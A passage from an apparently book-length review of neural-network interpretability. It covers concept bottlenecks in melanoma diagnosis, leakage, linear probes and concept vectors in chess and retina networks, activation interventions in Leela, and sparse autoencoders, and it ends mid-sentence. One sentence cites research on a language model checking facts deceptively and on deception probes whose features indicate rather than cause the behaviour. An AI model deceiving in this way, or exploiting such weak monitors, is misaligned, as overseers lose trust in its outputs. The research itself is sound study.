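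The network's most common reason for diagnosing a nevus was "melanoma simulator", meaning a benign lesion that looks like a melanoma. It learned this habit from one annotator, who had chosen the label for most of the nevi, and many clinicians in the test did not accept it. The label also hardly describes a visible sign, since an annotator who knows the biopsy result can apply it to any suspicious-looking mole that turned out to be harmless. The diagnostic rule counts only melanoma criteria, so the nevus criteria do not affect the diagnosis they appear to explain.

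The rise in region scores from 0.39 to 0.48 is unsurprising because training directly rewarded the network for matching dermatologists' outlines. Chanda and colleagues compared the network's regions with the ordinary network's, not with a second clinician's, so it is hard to tell how close 0.48 comes to the level of agreement between experts.

A more lenient score can make a match look much better. In *Explainability agreement between dermatologists and five visual explanations techniques* (Giavina-Bianchi, Vitor and colleagues, 2023), two dermatologists graded 100 images of melanomas that the network had classified correctly. They scored each from 0 to 2 for asymmetry, irregular borders and mixed colours, then graded the heat maps for the same properties. Grad-CAM reached 93.6% agreement, including partial agreement. High agreement is easy to reach with three grades and mostly abnormal lesions,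 and it is weak evidence of whether the network relied on those properties.

### What the explanations did for clinicians

The clinicians' balanced accuracy rose from 66.2% without help to 72.3% when they saw the network's diagnosis, and to 73.2% when they also saw the criteria and regions it gave as reasons. The second gain was not statistically significant, and the clinicians still did worse than the network alone. Allen, Yawson and colleagues (2024), in *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools*, found that AI support raised dermatologists' accuracy in all nine of the studies they reviewed. There is therefore much stronger evidence that clinicians benefit from the diagnosis than from the explanation.

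Confidence and trust rose more clearly with explanations, by about 12% for the clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses and about 18% for their trust in the network's diagnoses. They also agreed with the network slightly more often, including when it was wrong. Agreement with wrong diagnoses rose from 63.0% to 67.9%, but this increase was not statistically significant. Although the explanations showed how strong the evidence was, the clinicians trusted the network's confident and uncertain diagnoses almost equally, at 6.95 and 6.96 out of 10.

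Higher trust is useful only if it helps clinicians tell right outputs from wrong ones, and there is no sign that it did, because their accuracy stayed flat. For melanomas, clinicians trusted the network somewhat more when its criteria overlapped with their own (a correlation of 0.23). A familiar explanation can therefore increase trust whether or not the diagnosis is right. Some of the increase in trust may have another cause, because most clinicians were seeing the same lesions for the third time and the explanations always came last.

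Clinicians who regularly took part in scientific discussions of skin images gained more from the explanations than from the diagnosis alone. Those who rarely examined such images did best with the diagnosis alone, and their accuracy fell the most when they also saw explanations. The correlation between experience and benefit was weak, at 0.2, but it fits the idea that criteria are most useful to people who can check them.

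### When criteria carry hidden information

A bottleneck can pass on information beyond the criteria it is trained to name, a problem known as leakage. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with a network that used two criteria, "is a 4" and "is a 5", to decide whether handwritten digits were odd or even. The images included no 4s or 5s, so the correct value of both criteria was always "no". The criteria should have been useless, leaving the network to guess with 50% accuracy, but it reached 69%.

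The extra information came from the graded scores. A 9 looks more like a 4 than a 0 does, so it may get a slightly higher score for "is a 4", even though both scores are low. The second part of the network can learn to use such differences. The scores carried this information even though Mahinpei and colleagues had first trained the network to score the criteria, without reference to odd and even numbers.

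The consequences are more serious in medicine. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that recommends cancer treatment using criteria from a local biopsy, such as tumour grade. Treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not among the criteria. During training, the network may encode signs of spread in the score for tumour grade. A doctor who reads the score would not know this, and correcting the score could change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to grade.

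Parisini and colleagues measure leakage with mutual information, written I(A; B), which is how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. A criterion's score Ĉ leaks information about the decision Y when it is more informative about Y than the criterion's true value C is, or I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y). Scores can also leak information about other criteria. The causes the researchers identify include an incomplete list of criteria and too little weight on predicting the criteria correctly.

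### Remedies for leakage

The simplest remedy is to round each score to yes or no before it reaches the second part of the network. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial data in which the criteria had no bearing on the answer. Accuracy stayed high with graded scores but fell to about 50% with rounded ones, as it should when the criteria are irrelevant. Rounding also discards useful uncertainty about borderline criteria. The paper proposes recovering some of it by running the network several times with random units switched off and averaging the results from the rounded scores.

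Rounding to yes or no may not be enough, because Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no criteria can together capture a lot about an image. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) traces the problem to the training objective, which rewards a representation for containing the criteria but does not penalise it for containing anything else. The paper proposes requiring each part of the representation to keep the information about its criterion and discard the rest.

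Tests for leakage have improved too. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) retrains a network after shuffling the criterion labels among the images. The shuffled labels carry no information about the images they are paired with, so a network that still performs well must be getting its information from somewhere else. The paper's own design showed no sign of leakage, but a "label-free" bottleneck, which replaces human labels for the criteria with scores from a vision-language model, leaked strongly.

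A network can have a low leakage score even when its criteria do not explain its answer. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), one of four designs scored almost zero because it computed its answer from the image instead of from its criteria.

Little can leak after the melanoma network has identified the criteria, because its rule only counts them. Leakage is more of a concern in the step from image to criterion. The annotators knew the diagnosis, which may have influenced the signs they reported. A detector for grey patterns could then do well on their labels by responding to anything typical of melanoma. Matching the dermatologists' outlines makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

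*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is desirable, because lists of criteria are rarely complete and a network restricted to an incomplete list must either leak or lose accuracy. In one experiment, bird-recognition networks had only 22 labelled attributes. A network without leakage identified 47.6% of birds correctly, while one with 500 extra unlabelled units identified 73.3%. The leaky network still responded properly to corrections, because its training had penalised wrong answers when it was given the correct criteria. On average, 4.3 of its five most heavily weighted inputs for each species were also among the other network's top five.

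These results undermine the claim that leakage always makes corrections useless, but they are less helpful for comparing a network's reasons with an expert's. The large gain in accuracy came from information that the 22 criteria do not describe, which could include a legitimate sign missing from the list or a shortcut. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that shortcuts are a concern but treats them as a general problem of neural networks. He also rightly points out that experts' explanations are often partial, but a partial explanation from a network is much more useful when readers can tell how much it leaves out.

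### Criteria labelled by vision-language models

Expert labels are expensive, so many newer systems get their criteria from a vision-language model. In *A two-step concept-based approach for enhanced interpretability and trust*, Patrício, Teixeira and Neves (2025) had one such model identify criteria in images of skin lesions, and a language model then gave a diagnosis based on that list. Without further training, the best combinations of models beat a standard concept bottleneck by 1.5% to 8% in balanced accuracy on three collections of images. A doctor can correct the criteria by editing ordinary text. Replacing all the predicted criteria with the recorded annotations improved the diagnoses substantially, so the model's criteria differed from the annotators' in ways that affected the diagnoses.

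*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) compared automatic labels with manual ones and found that their quality depended heavily on the subject. For bird attributes, the best model was right about 97% of the time when it reported an attribute, and it found 90% of those present. For celebrities' facial attributes, the best model scored just under 70% on both measures. For simple computer-generated shapes, the model with the most reliable labels scored only about 30%, perhaps because such images were unlike its training data.

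A network could answer accurately even when it identified the criteria poorly. When classifying people in celebrity photographs as male or female, a label-free bottleneck scored 0.99 out of 1 for its answers but only 0.41 for its criteria. A network trained on manual labels scored 0.95 for its answers and 0.75 for its criteria. The label-free network also had more leakage on this task, though it had less on the bird photographs. Debole and colleagues tested fairly small models, and better ones have appeared since, so automatic labels may well have improved. Developers cannot tell from the accuracy of the final answers, so they still need expert labels for at least a sample of images to check the criteria.

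## Testing whether a network has learned an expert's concept

Designers train a concept bottleneck to score experts' criteria. Most networks learn only from final answers, but their activations may still come to track experts' concepts. A concept is a property of inputs that people can name and apply to new cases, such as "the queen can be captured". Researchers look for a concept with a probe, a simple model trained to predict the concept from a network's activations. An accurate probe shows that the concept is easy to read from the activations, but researchers need further experiments to find out whether the network relies on it.

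### How a probe works

The steps below follow *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021), which probed a chess program. Chess suits the method because many chess concepts have exact definitions.

1. Write the concept as a function c(x) that gives a number for every input x. "Has both bishops" is 1 or 0 for each chess position, while a score for how freely the pieces can move takes many values.
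2. Run the trained network on many positions and record the activations z₁ to zₙ at one layer.
3. Fit the probe, g = w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ + b, by choosing the weights w and the constant b that bring g as close as possible to c(x).
4. Compare the probe's predictions with the true values on positions that played no part in the fitting.

The probe is deliberately simple, because a powerful one could compute the concept from any activations that recorded where the pieces stood, and its success would be weak evidence that the network had learned it. McGrath and colleagues also add a penalty, λΣ|wᵢ|, which pushes most of the weights to zero. This makes the probe sparse, meaning that it uses only a small fraction of the activations.

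The usual score for a concept with many values is r²:

r² = 1 − Σ(c − g)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

Here c̄ is the concept's average over the test positions. The fraction compares the probe's squared errors with those from always predicting the average. Suppose the concept has a variance of 4, which is the mean squared error from always predicting the average. If the probe's mean squared error is 1, then r² = 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that does no better than predicting the average scores 0. For yes-or-no concepts, McGrath and colleagues used equal numbers of "yes" and "no" positions and rescaled accuracy in the same way, so guessing scores 0 and a probe that is right 90% of the time scores 0.8.

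A high score means little without two controls. One is to fit the same kind of probe to the raw input. The input to a chess network already records where every piece stands, so a probe can count pawns without using the network's layers. A layer can't add information about the position, but it can put that information into a form that a simple probe can read. A higher score on the layer than on the input is evidence that it has done so.

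The other control replaces the concept with random numbers. This tests whether the probe can fit almost any set of values, which it might if it has thousands of activations to draw on. Language researchers similarly give each word a random label, because a probe can score well by memorising words, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) notes.

### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

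AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. This makes it a better test than a medical classifier, which is trained on labels that already contain human categories. If AlphaZero's activations track human chess concepts, it must have learned those concepts from the game itself.

The program combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. Given a position, the network outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's result. McGrath and colleagues, whose team included the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, studied the network without the search. They probed each of its 20 layers at many points during a million training steps, using positions from a database of human games. They trained most probes on up to 100,000 positions and tested them on another 30,000.

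Many of the concepts came from Stockfish 8, a chess engine that evaluates positions using rules its programmers wrote by hand. It gives separate scores for material (the value of the pieces on the board), mobility, king safety, threats and other features, and combines them into a total. McGrath and colleagues wrote another 116 concepts themselves, including forks, pins and whether the opponent threatens checkmate. The expert in this comparison is therefore mostly software. It encodes a great deal of human chess knowledge, but McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that no grandmaster would judge every position as Stockfish does.

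Early in training, the probes recovered little beyond what was obvious from the board. Scores for many concepts began to rise at around 32,000 steps, when AlphaZero's opening moves were also changing rapidly. By step 64,000, r² for Stockfish's total score was above 0.75 from the tenth layer. A weighted sum of a small part of AlphaZero's activations could reproduce about three quarters of the variation in this hand-designed score. Many concepts were easier to recover from the layers than from the raw board, and a second training run gave very similar results.

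The probes could also detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate in one move, and did so better in later layers. Recognising such a threat requires working out what the opponent could play, so McGrath and colleagues conclude that the network looks at least one move ahead before any search begins. Probes for whether the queen could be captured improved over the first several layers. The network's design makes this likely, because each layer passes information only between nearby squares, so an attack along a long diagonal takes several layers to register.

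McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict AlphaZero's estimate of a game's result from the concepts alone. Material began to predict it at about 16,000 training steps, and king safety, threats and mobility from about 32,000. The weights for the pieces settled close to the values chess players commonly use. Kramnik, who had not yet seen these results, compared games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training. He found that the version at 32,000 steps had a solid grasp of material, which the version at 16,000 lacked, and that the version at 64,000 was better at judging king safety.

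Kramnik based his account on the games, without looking at any activations, and it fits the order in which the concepts began to predict AlphaZero's estimate of who would win. This agreement is good evidence that AlphaZero's play came to reflect these concepts. It is weaker evidence about how the network computes its estimate, because king safety affects who wins and would help predict any strong player's estimates, however that player arrived at them.

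### Concepts that fade and concepts that the probes missed

Some concepts were easiest to recover partway through the trained network. The scores for threats, difference in material and imbalance (a comparison of which kinds of piece each side has) peaked in an early layer and then fell sharply. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network either uses these concepts as intermediate results and then discards them, or stores them in a form that a linear probe cannot read. A researcher who examined only the last layer would have missed these concepts.

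Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found a similar decline in a different network, which plays at grandmaster level without search. Their best probes recognised six strategic concepts, such as control of the centre, with 77% to 86% accuracy. By layer 15 of 18, accuracy had typically fallen to 50% to 65%. They conclude that the deeper layers, which contribute most to strong play, drift towards "alien" representations.

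That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The network may already have used a concept in earlier layers even if the concept is hard to read in late ones, as McGrath and colleagues suggest. The main results also lack a probe of the raw board, so it is unclear how much of the high accuracy in early layers came from the network.

Lomasov and colleagues also tested Chess960, a variant in which the pieces start in random places on the back row. Accuracy for knight outposts (well-placed, secure knights) fell from 83.6% to 72.4% when they applied a probe fitted to ordinary positions. They attribute such drops to memorised patterns in the network. The probe may also have been too closely fitted to ordinary positions, and they had only 240 Chess960 positions to fit a new one.

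In AlphaZero, the concepts that the probes could not recover mostly involved pawns. One was the number of a player's pawns on squares of the same colour as the player's only bishop. The sparsity penalty may explain this. Each side starts with eight pawns, so information about them may be spread over many activations, and a probe that can use only a few will miss much of it. A low score therefore doesn't show that a concept is absent. Repeated mistakes, such as those that exposed a weakness in strong Go programs, are better evidence of absence.

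Probes can also test only for concepts that someone has already defined, so they could not have found the new chess concepts that researchers later extracted from AlphaZero and taught to grandmasters.

### What the probe's errors had in common

The probe for Stockfish's total score at layer 10 of the fully trained network had an r² of 0.75, and McGrath and colleagues examined the largest 0.05% of its errors on the test positions. In 12 of these cases, the probe gave White a better score than Stockfish did, and Black's queen could be taken in all 12.

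A difference in how the two programs search may explain the pattern. Stockfish extends its search until a sequence of captures is over. Its evaluation of a single position can ignore a queen that is about to be captured, because the search will count the loss. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to account for the coming capture. The probe was fitted to predict Stockfish's score, but from AlphaZero's activations, which apparently already reflected the expected loss of the queen.

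McGrath and colleagues call this a "difference of opinion" because the errors occurred in positions that shared an obvious feature, whereas errors that were only noise would have nothing in common. The positions also produced similar activations. The researchers found this pattern in the first combination of concept, layer and training step they examined, and they did not adjust the cut-off, so they did not select it from many attempts.

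A few positions at the extreme cannot show how often a disagreement has a meaningful cause, and McGrath and colleagues expect that many probe errors are simple failures of the probe. But a mismatch with an expert's concept still deserves a closer look, because here the network's departure from Stockfish made sense given how each program works, and an overall score would have counted it only as error.

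### Concept activation vectors

Few medical concepts have a formula like the ones in a chess engine. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, showed that a set of examples can define a concept instead. To define "striped", a researcher collects pictures of striped things, sometimes only about 30, and a set of random pictures. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets by the activations they produce at one layer of the network. The concept activation vector, v, is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing toward the striped side.

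Kim and colleagues then measure how the network's output responds to a small step in that direction:

S(x) = ∇hₖ(f(x)) · v

Here f(x) is the activations that image x produces, and hₖ is the rest of the network, which turns those activations into a score for class k, such as "zebra". The gradient ∇hₖ lists how fast the score rises with each activation. In a layer with only two activations, a gradient of (0.5, −0.2) and a vector of (0.6, 0.8) would give S = 0.30 − 0.16 = 0.14. Since S is positive, making the activations slightly more "striped" would raise the zebra score. The concept's overall score for a class, called TCAV, is the share of that class's images for which S is positive.

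Even a meaningless set of pictures produces a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random pictures, and reject a concept unless its TCAV scores differ consistently from 0.5. In one layer of an image classifier, this test rejected the concept "dotted" for pictures of zebras despite its high score.

They also applied the method to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. The grades run from 0 (no disease) to 4 (the most severe), and doctors look for different signs at each grade. For grade 4, the TCAV scores were high for the signs that doctors use and low for an irrelevant one. For grade 1, the score was high for microaneurysms, which are a sign of that grade, but also for another sign (HMA in the study's labels) that is more typical of grade 2. The network often graded cases as 2 when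 the correct grade was 1. The doctor who reviewed the results said she would want to tell the network to put less weight on HMA for grade 1.

The doctors' criteria thus suggest that the network kept making the same error because it did not properly separate the signs of two neighbouring grades. This does not fully explain the error, because a positive sensitivity means that the grade 2 sign raised the score for grade 1, which would not by itself push mild cases up to grade 2. One expert's reading of one network is also limited evidence for a general claim about medical use.

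A high TCAV score also leaves open how much of the decision the concept accounts for. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, describe a completeness score for a whole set of concepts:

completeness = (accuracy using only the concepts − chance) / (network's accuracy − chance)

If a network is right 90% of the time, guessing is right 50% of the time, and predictions from the concepts alone are right 80% of the time, the concepts' completeness is (80 − 50)/(90 − 50), or 0.75. Leaving out a single concept can reduce completeness to zero. Suppose a network detects whether an odd number of ten independent features are present, each with a probability of one half. Someone who knows nine of the features can still only guess the answer.

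### Why a readable concept may be unused

The main objection to probing is that a probe can recover a concept that has no effect on the network's decision. An X-ray network might contain enough information to reveal a patient's sex but not use it when diagnosing pneumonia. *ICON decomposition* (2026) reports that in earlier experiments, probes recovered concepts that were irrelevant to a network's task, and removing a property that a probe could recover often left the predictions unchanged.

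A probe may also have detected something that is only correlated with the concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of word frequency, which is correlated with part of speech, so a probe for nouns might be detecting how common a word is. Testing on new cases doesn't solve this, because the same correlation usually holds there too. Concept activation vectors have the same weakness. When Kim and colleagues used a vector for "CEO" to sort pictures of stripes, pinstripes ranked highest, which suggests the vector had partly captured business suits. The network's prediction of a class can be sensitive to such a vector even if the network has no concept of a chief executive.

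Researchers can answer the objection directly by changing the activations and observing the output. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) sets a strict standard for this test, called intervention faithfulness. The experimenter shifts the concept's value in the activations by a chosen amount and checks whether the output changes as much as it should. For example, if the correct output is always twice the concept's value, shifting the value from 3 to 4 should move the output from 6 to 8. If the output stays at 6, the network does not use the direction that the probe found.

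Such interventions on language models have often supported the objection. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examined a model that was checking facts truthfully or deceptively, and altered the internal features that a deception probe relied on. Many of these features indicated the behaviour without causing it. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) found that, in two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the features behind a probe's score were mostly different from those behind the generated text.

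Interventions can also be hard to interpret, as McGrath and colleagues note about their own results. Chess concepts depend on one another. If a queen shields its king from attack, moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check, which changes another concept. Changing the activations directly avoids that problem but may put the network into a state that no real position would produce. In the image-and-text model BAGEL, a probe could read the information researchers were looking for, but removing that information did not have the specific effect they expected. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) concludes that the information was entangled with the model's general abilities. A failed intervention therefore does not prove that a network does not use a concept.

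### Using a concept to win at Hex

A less invasive test puts the network in a situation where it can succeed only by acting on the concept. In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) ran such a test on a version of AlphaZero trained to play Hex. The two players take turns filling cells on a board, and each tries to build an unbroken chain between their own two edges. Beginners learn patterns such as the bridge, in which two pieces can connect through either of two empty cells. If the opponent takes one cell, the player can connect the pieces by taking the other.

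Lovering and colleagues first probed for nine such concepts. As a control, they rearranged the cells of every board in the same way, which kept the information but left the patterns with no meaning in Hex. The probes did better on the real boards, so the network had encoded something specific to the game.

They then built 100 test boards for each concept. On the boards for useful patterns such as the bridge, the program would win only if it made the moves the concept calls for. By the end of training, it could use all of these patterns to win. Its search passed the tests before the network did, and the probes started to improve later than its play did. Apparently, search found the concepts first, and the network then learned them because its training rewarded it for predicting the moves the search preferred.

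The program did worse with dead cells, which cannot affect the result whichever player fills them. A good player never wastes a move on one, but the program did so in about 25% of the tests. The probes also recovered this concept less well. Training rewarded only winning, so it did little to discourage pointless moves once the result was settled. A network can evidently play very well without fully learning a concept that human players value.

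The agreement between probes and play makes it more likely that the program used the concepts, but doesn't prove that it did. Lovering and colleagues did not alter the activations or show that failing to recognise a pattern on a particular board led to a mistake on that board. They also note that a program could pass all the tests for useful patterns with the single rule of interrupting an opponent who is about to win. The scores varied between patterns, which suggests that the program did more than follow that rule.

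### Changing a chess network's calculation of future moves

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) altered activations in the network of Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine similar to AlphaZero, with the engine's search switched off. They wanted to know whether the network alone works out future moves, as human players do, or recognises good moves from the look of the current position.

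"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" uses about 22,500 puzzles that Leela's network solved and a weaker version did not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn has to capture it, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. A network that looks ahead should have information about the rook's move before it chooses the knight's.

Jenner and colleagues changed each chess puzzle slightly, for example by adding or removing a piece, so that it had a different best move. They then ran the network, Leela, on both versions. Leela has separate activations for each square of the board, so they could copy one square's activations from the changed puzzle into the run on the original. If this made the original puzzle's correct move much less likely, that square had held information the network needed.

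The square where the third move would land, h4 in the example, mattered far more than most others. Replacing its activations at layer 10 reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, equivalent to a fall in probability from 50% to 13%. Replacing those of the most influential other square in each puzzle reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average. This comparison excludes the square of the first move and the square that had been changed.

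Jenner and colleagues also found a component of the network that passes this information from the square of the third move back to the square of the first. The network has about 1.5 million numbers that each control one such connection. When the researchers set the number for this connection to zero, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A fall of 1.5 would lower a probability of 50% to 18%. Removing the component's other 4,095 connections together had much less effect.

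Other components follow the way particular pieces move. When the third move was a rook move, Jenner and colleagues blocked the rook components from carrying information out of the square where the rook would land. Doing this with the components for whichever piece made the third move reduced the log odds of the first move by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Blocking the components for other pieces did little. The network therefore seems to work out what the piece would do on its new square when choosing its current move.

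A probe could predict where the third move would land with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a copy of the network with random weights. This shows that the future move can be read from the activations, but the result carries much weight only because interventions show that information stored on that move's square affects the decision.

These results apply to difficult puzzles with a single best line, chosen because they were likely to require calculation. Leela may well rely on simpler patterns elsewhere. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the work and found that the network could process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considered alternative lines. How far it looked ahead depended heavily on the position.

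### When the network finds the right move and plays another

A concept may affect the output without determining it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) examined which move Leela's network would output if it stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 difficult puzzles in which an earlier layer gave the winning move but the final layer gave a different one. In 97% of these, the network estimated higher winning chances after the correct move than after the move it output.

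The network still calculated future moves on these puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues repeated the experiments of Jenner and colleagues on them and got similar results, with somewhat weaker effects. Probes recovered the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on puzzles that the network solved. The correct line influenced the output, but something later in the network outweighed it.

About 87% of the rejected solutions involved a sacrifice, and the network usually replaced the correct move with a quiet one. Sandmann and colleagues used Stockfish's concepts to describe how the network's preferred moves changed from layer to layer. Late layers increasingly favoured moves that protected the network's own king and reduced the opponent's threats.

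To test whether this caution caused the mistakes, the researchers shifted the activations near the end of the network in a direction that reduced its preference for limiting the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong in this way. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same shift led the network to solve 519 more puzzles but fail 129 that it had solved before. Shifts in random directions helped much less.

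The experiment is strong evidence that a preference people can describe, for safe moves over risky ones, affects what the network plays. Caution may not be the whole explanation, because the shift also let the network solve about a third of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before. The experiment also doesn't show that the network represents threats as Stockfish defines them. Sandmann and colleagues found the direction by calculating which change in the activations would make the network choose moves that Stockfish scores as less cautious, not by probing for threats. The network's preference for the safer moves could therefore have a quite different basis.

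## Concepts found inside networks that nobody specified

If a chess network relies on a pattern that no player has noticed, nobody will think to define it and fit a probe for it. Unsupervised methods don't need a definition, because researchers first search the activations for recurring patterns and then check whether an expert recognises them. McGrath and colleagues tried such a method alongside their probes and found several patterns in AlphaZero's activations that people could interpret.

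The obvious way to look for concepts in a network is to collect the inputs that activate a single unit most strongly and see what they share, but sometimes they seem to share nothing. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, recalls a famous unit in an image network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network with more features than units spreads each feature over several units, so each unit serves several features. If that is right, researchers have to separate the features before naming them.

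### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents the original network's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. It does not change the original network.

1. Run the original network on many inputs and record its activations at one layer, written h.
2. Compute how active each feature is: fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · h + bᵢ), where training sets the weights eᵢ and the constant bᵢ. There are usually many more features than units, but most features are at zero for any one input.
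3. Rebuild the activations from the features: ĥ = c + Σ fᵢdᵢ. Here c is a constant, and dᵢ is a direction of length 1, a fixed pattern of activations that feature i adds in proportion to fᵢ.
4. Adjust the autoencoder's weights to minimise the loss, averaged over all inputs:

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt activations. The second penalises active features, and λ sets how heavily it counts.

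Suppose a layer has only two activations, h = (3, 4), and the autoencoder has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild h as 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, or as 5 times the third. The error is zero either way, but with λ = 0.1 the penalty is 0.7 for using two features and 0.5 for using one, so training favours the single feature. Nobody has specified what the third direction means, and the autoencoder learns it only if that combination of activations keeps recurring.

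The features found depend on the settings. When the set of features is larger, one broad feature may split into several narrow ones, so the number of features is not a count of the concepts in the network.

### Naming a feature and testing the name

Training produces the features as numbers in a list. A person names one by looking at the inputs that activate it most and describing what they have in common. Researchers had already done this with ordinary units. For *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), online workers looked at the images that most activated a unit, with the relevant regions highlighted, and summarised them in one sentence. Three people described each unit, usually in about 30 seconds. Their descriptions included "peacock tail feathers" and "rusty objects".

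An autoencoder can have millions of features, too many to name by hand. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* uses language models to name them and proposes five ways to score the names.

The basic way to test a feature's name is to see whether a person or a second model can use it to pick out which new inputs activate the feature. The inputs that do not activate it matter as much as those that do. If a feature responds only to owls, the name "bird" will pass the test when the other pictures show buildings but fail when they show ducks. Even an accurate name describes only when the feature is active. To learn whether the network relies on the feature, researchers have to change it and observe the output, as with probes.

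### Protein features and an expert database

Experts have already described many of the protein properties that a network's features could be named after. The Swiss-Prot database contains curators' annotations of what is known about each protein, such as where it binds other molecules. *InterPLM* (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on a protein language model, a network that learns from proteins' amino acid sequences, and compared the resulting features with these annotations.

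One way to score such a comparison is the Dice coefficient, which Chanda and colleagues used for lists of melanoma criteria. Suppose a feature is active at 100 positions in a set of proteins, Swiss-Prot lists 200 positions as binding sites, and 80 positions are in both. The score is 2 × 80 / (100 + 200), or 0.53. The feature is a fairly reliable sign of a binding site but misses most binding sites, perhaps because it responds to only one kind. The number of matched features depends on what score researchers count as a match.

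*InterPLM* matched 2,548 autoencoder features per layer to Swiss-Prot concepts, compared with 46 of the network's own units. It presents this difference as strong evidence of superposition. Part of the difference may arise because an autoencoder usually has many more features than the layer has units, and several features can match the same annotation.

Some of the features that match no Swiss-Prot annotation probably reflect real biology missing from the database. Feature descriptions written by a language model predicted well which proteins would strongly activate a feature, even for unmatched features. In some cases, a feature's activity pointed to a missing annotation. Other unmatched features may be fragments of a concept, or combinations that help to rebuild the activations but mean nothing to a biologist.

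A feature may also come from the data rather than from anything the network learned. When *InterPLM* applied the method to a randomised model, some features still identified particular amino acids. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, report that sparse autoencoders, probes and attribution methods can all produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance matches. Comparing thousands of features with a long list of annotations carries the same risk. A count of named features is much more convincing when a random network, scored the same way, produces far fewer.

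Cammarata doubts that researchers need the autoencoder. Almost no units were easy to interpret in the last layer of InceptionV1, the image network behind much of the early evidence for superposition. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% were. He concludes that superposition was the wrong explanation for that network. The essay is an informal working hypothesis, but its result is a good reason to check a network's own units before training an autoencoder on them. The protein model may be different, since so few of its units matched anything in Swiss-Prot.

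### Five people name a bird network's features

In *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues (2018) tested how far people agree when they name a network's features themselves. They used a network that recognises bird species, and for each of 12 species they trained a small add-on that condensed 4,096 activations into five features. The add-on reproduced the network's decisions almost exactly. Heat maps showed which part of each photograph had activated a feature, and five annotators sorted the maps into groups and named them. The annotators didn't have to recognise the species, and most of their names were for body parts.

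For most species, the annotators left roughly 20% to 40% of the maps unnamed. Usually either all five annotators named a map or none did. Some of the unnamed maps highlighted the edge of the photograph or the background, which could be a sign of a shortcut. For others, the annotator could see what the map showed but found too few similar maps to make a group.

Hamidi-Haines and colleagues then matched the groups made by the two members of each pair, using only the maps that both had named. When each group could match only one other, 78% of the maps fell in matching groups. The figure was 91% when one person's group could match several of the other's, such as "wing" with both "open wing" and "body". Some agreement would occur by chance, because each species had only a few groups. The wording was much less consistent, and Hamidi-Haines and colleagues warn against trusting a label's exact meaning.

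The features were also less consistent than their names suggest, since on average only about half of a feature's named maps had its most common name. The names could still be informative. In one annotator's labels, "eye" alone explained 88% of the black-capped vireo images. The bird has conspicuous white "spectacles" around its eyes, so an ornithologist might accept that reason, but the label doesn't show whether the network responds to the spectacles or to something else about the eye.

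### Extracting new chess concepts from AlphaZero

The protein and bird studies mostly test whether people can recognise what a network has found. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that the best human players did not have, and then tried to teach them. They define a concept as a "unit of knowledge", meaning that it must be useful for a task and another player must be able to learn it.

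The method relies on AlphaZero's search, which explores many continuations of a position and settles on the one it rates highest. Schut and colleagues assumed that some concept accounts for the preference. They recorded the activations z⁺ₜ after t moves of the chosen line and z⁻ₜ after t moves of an inferior one, and looked for a vector v that satisfies

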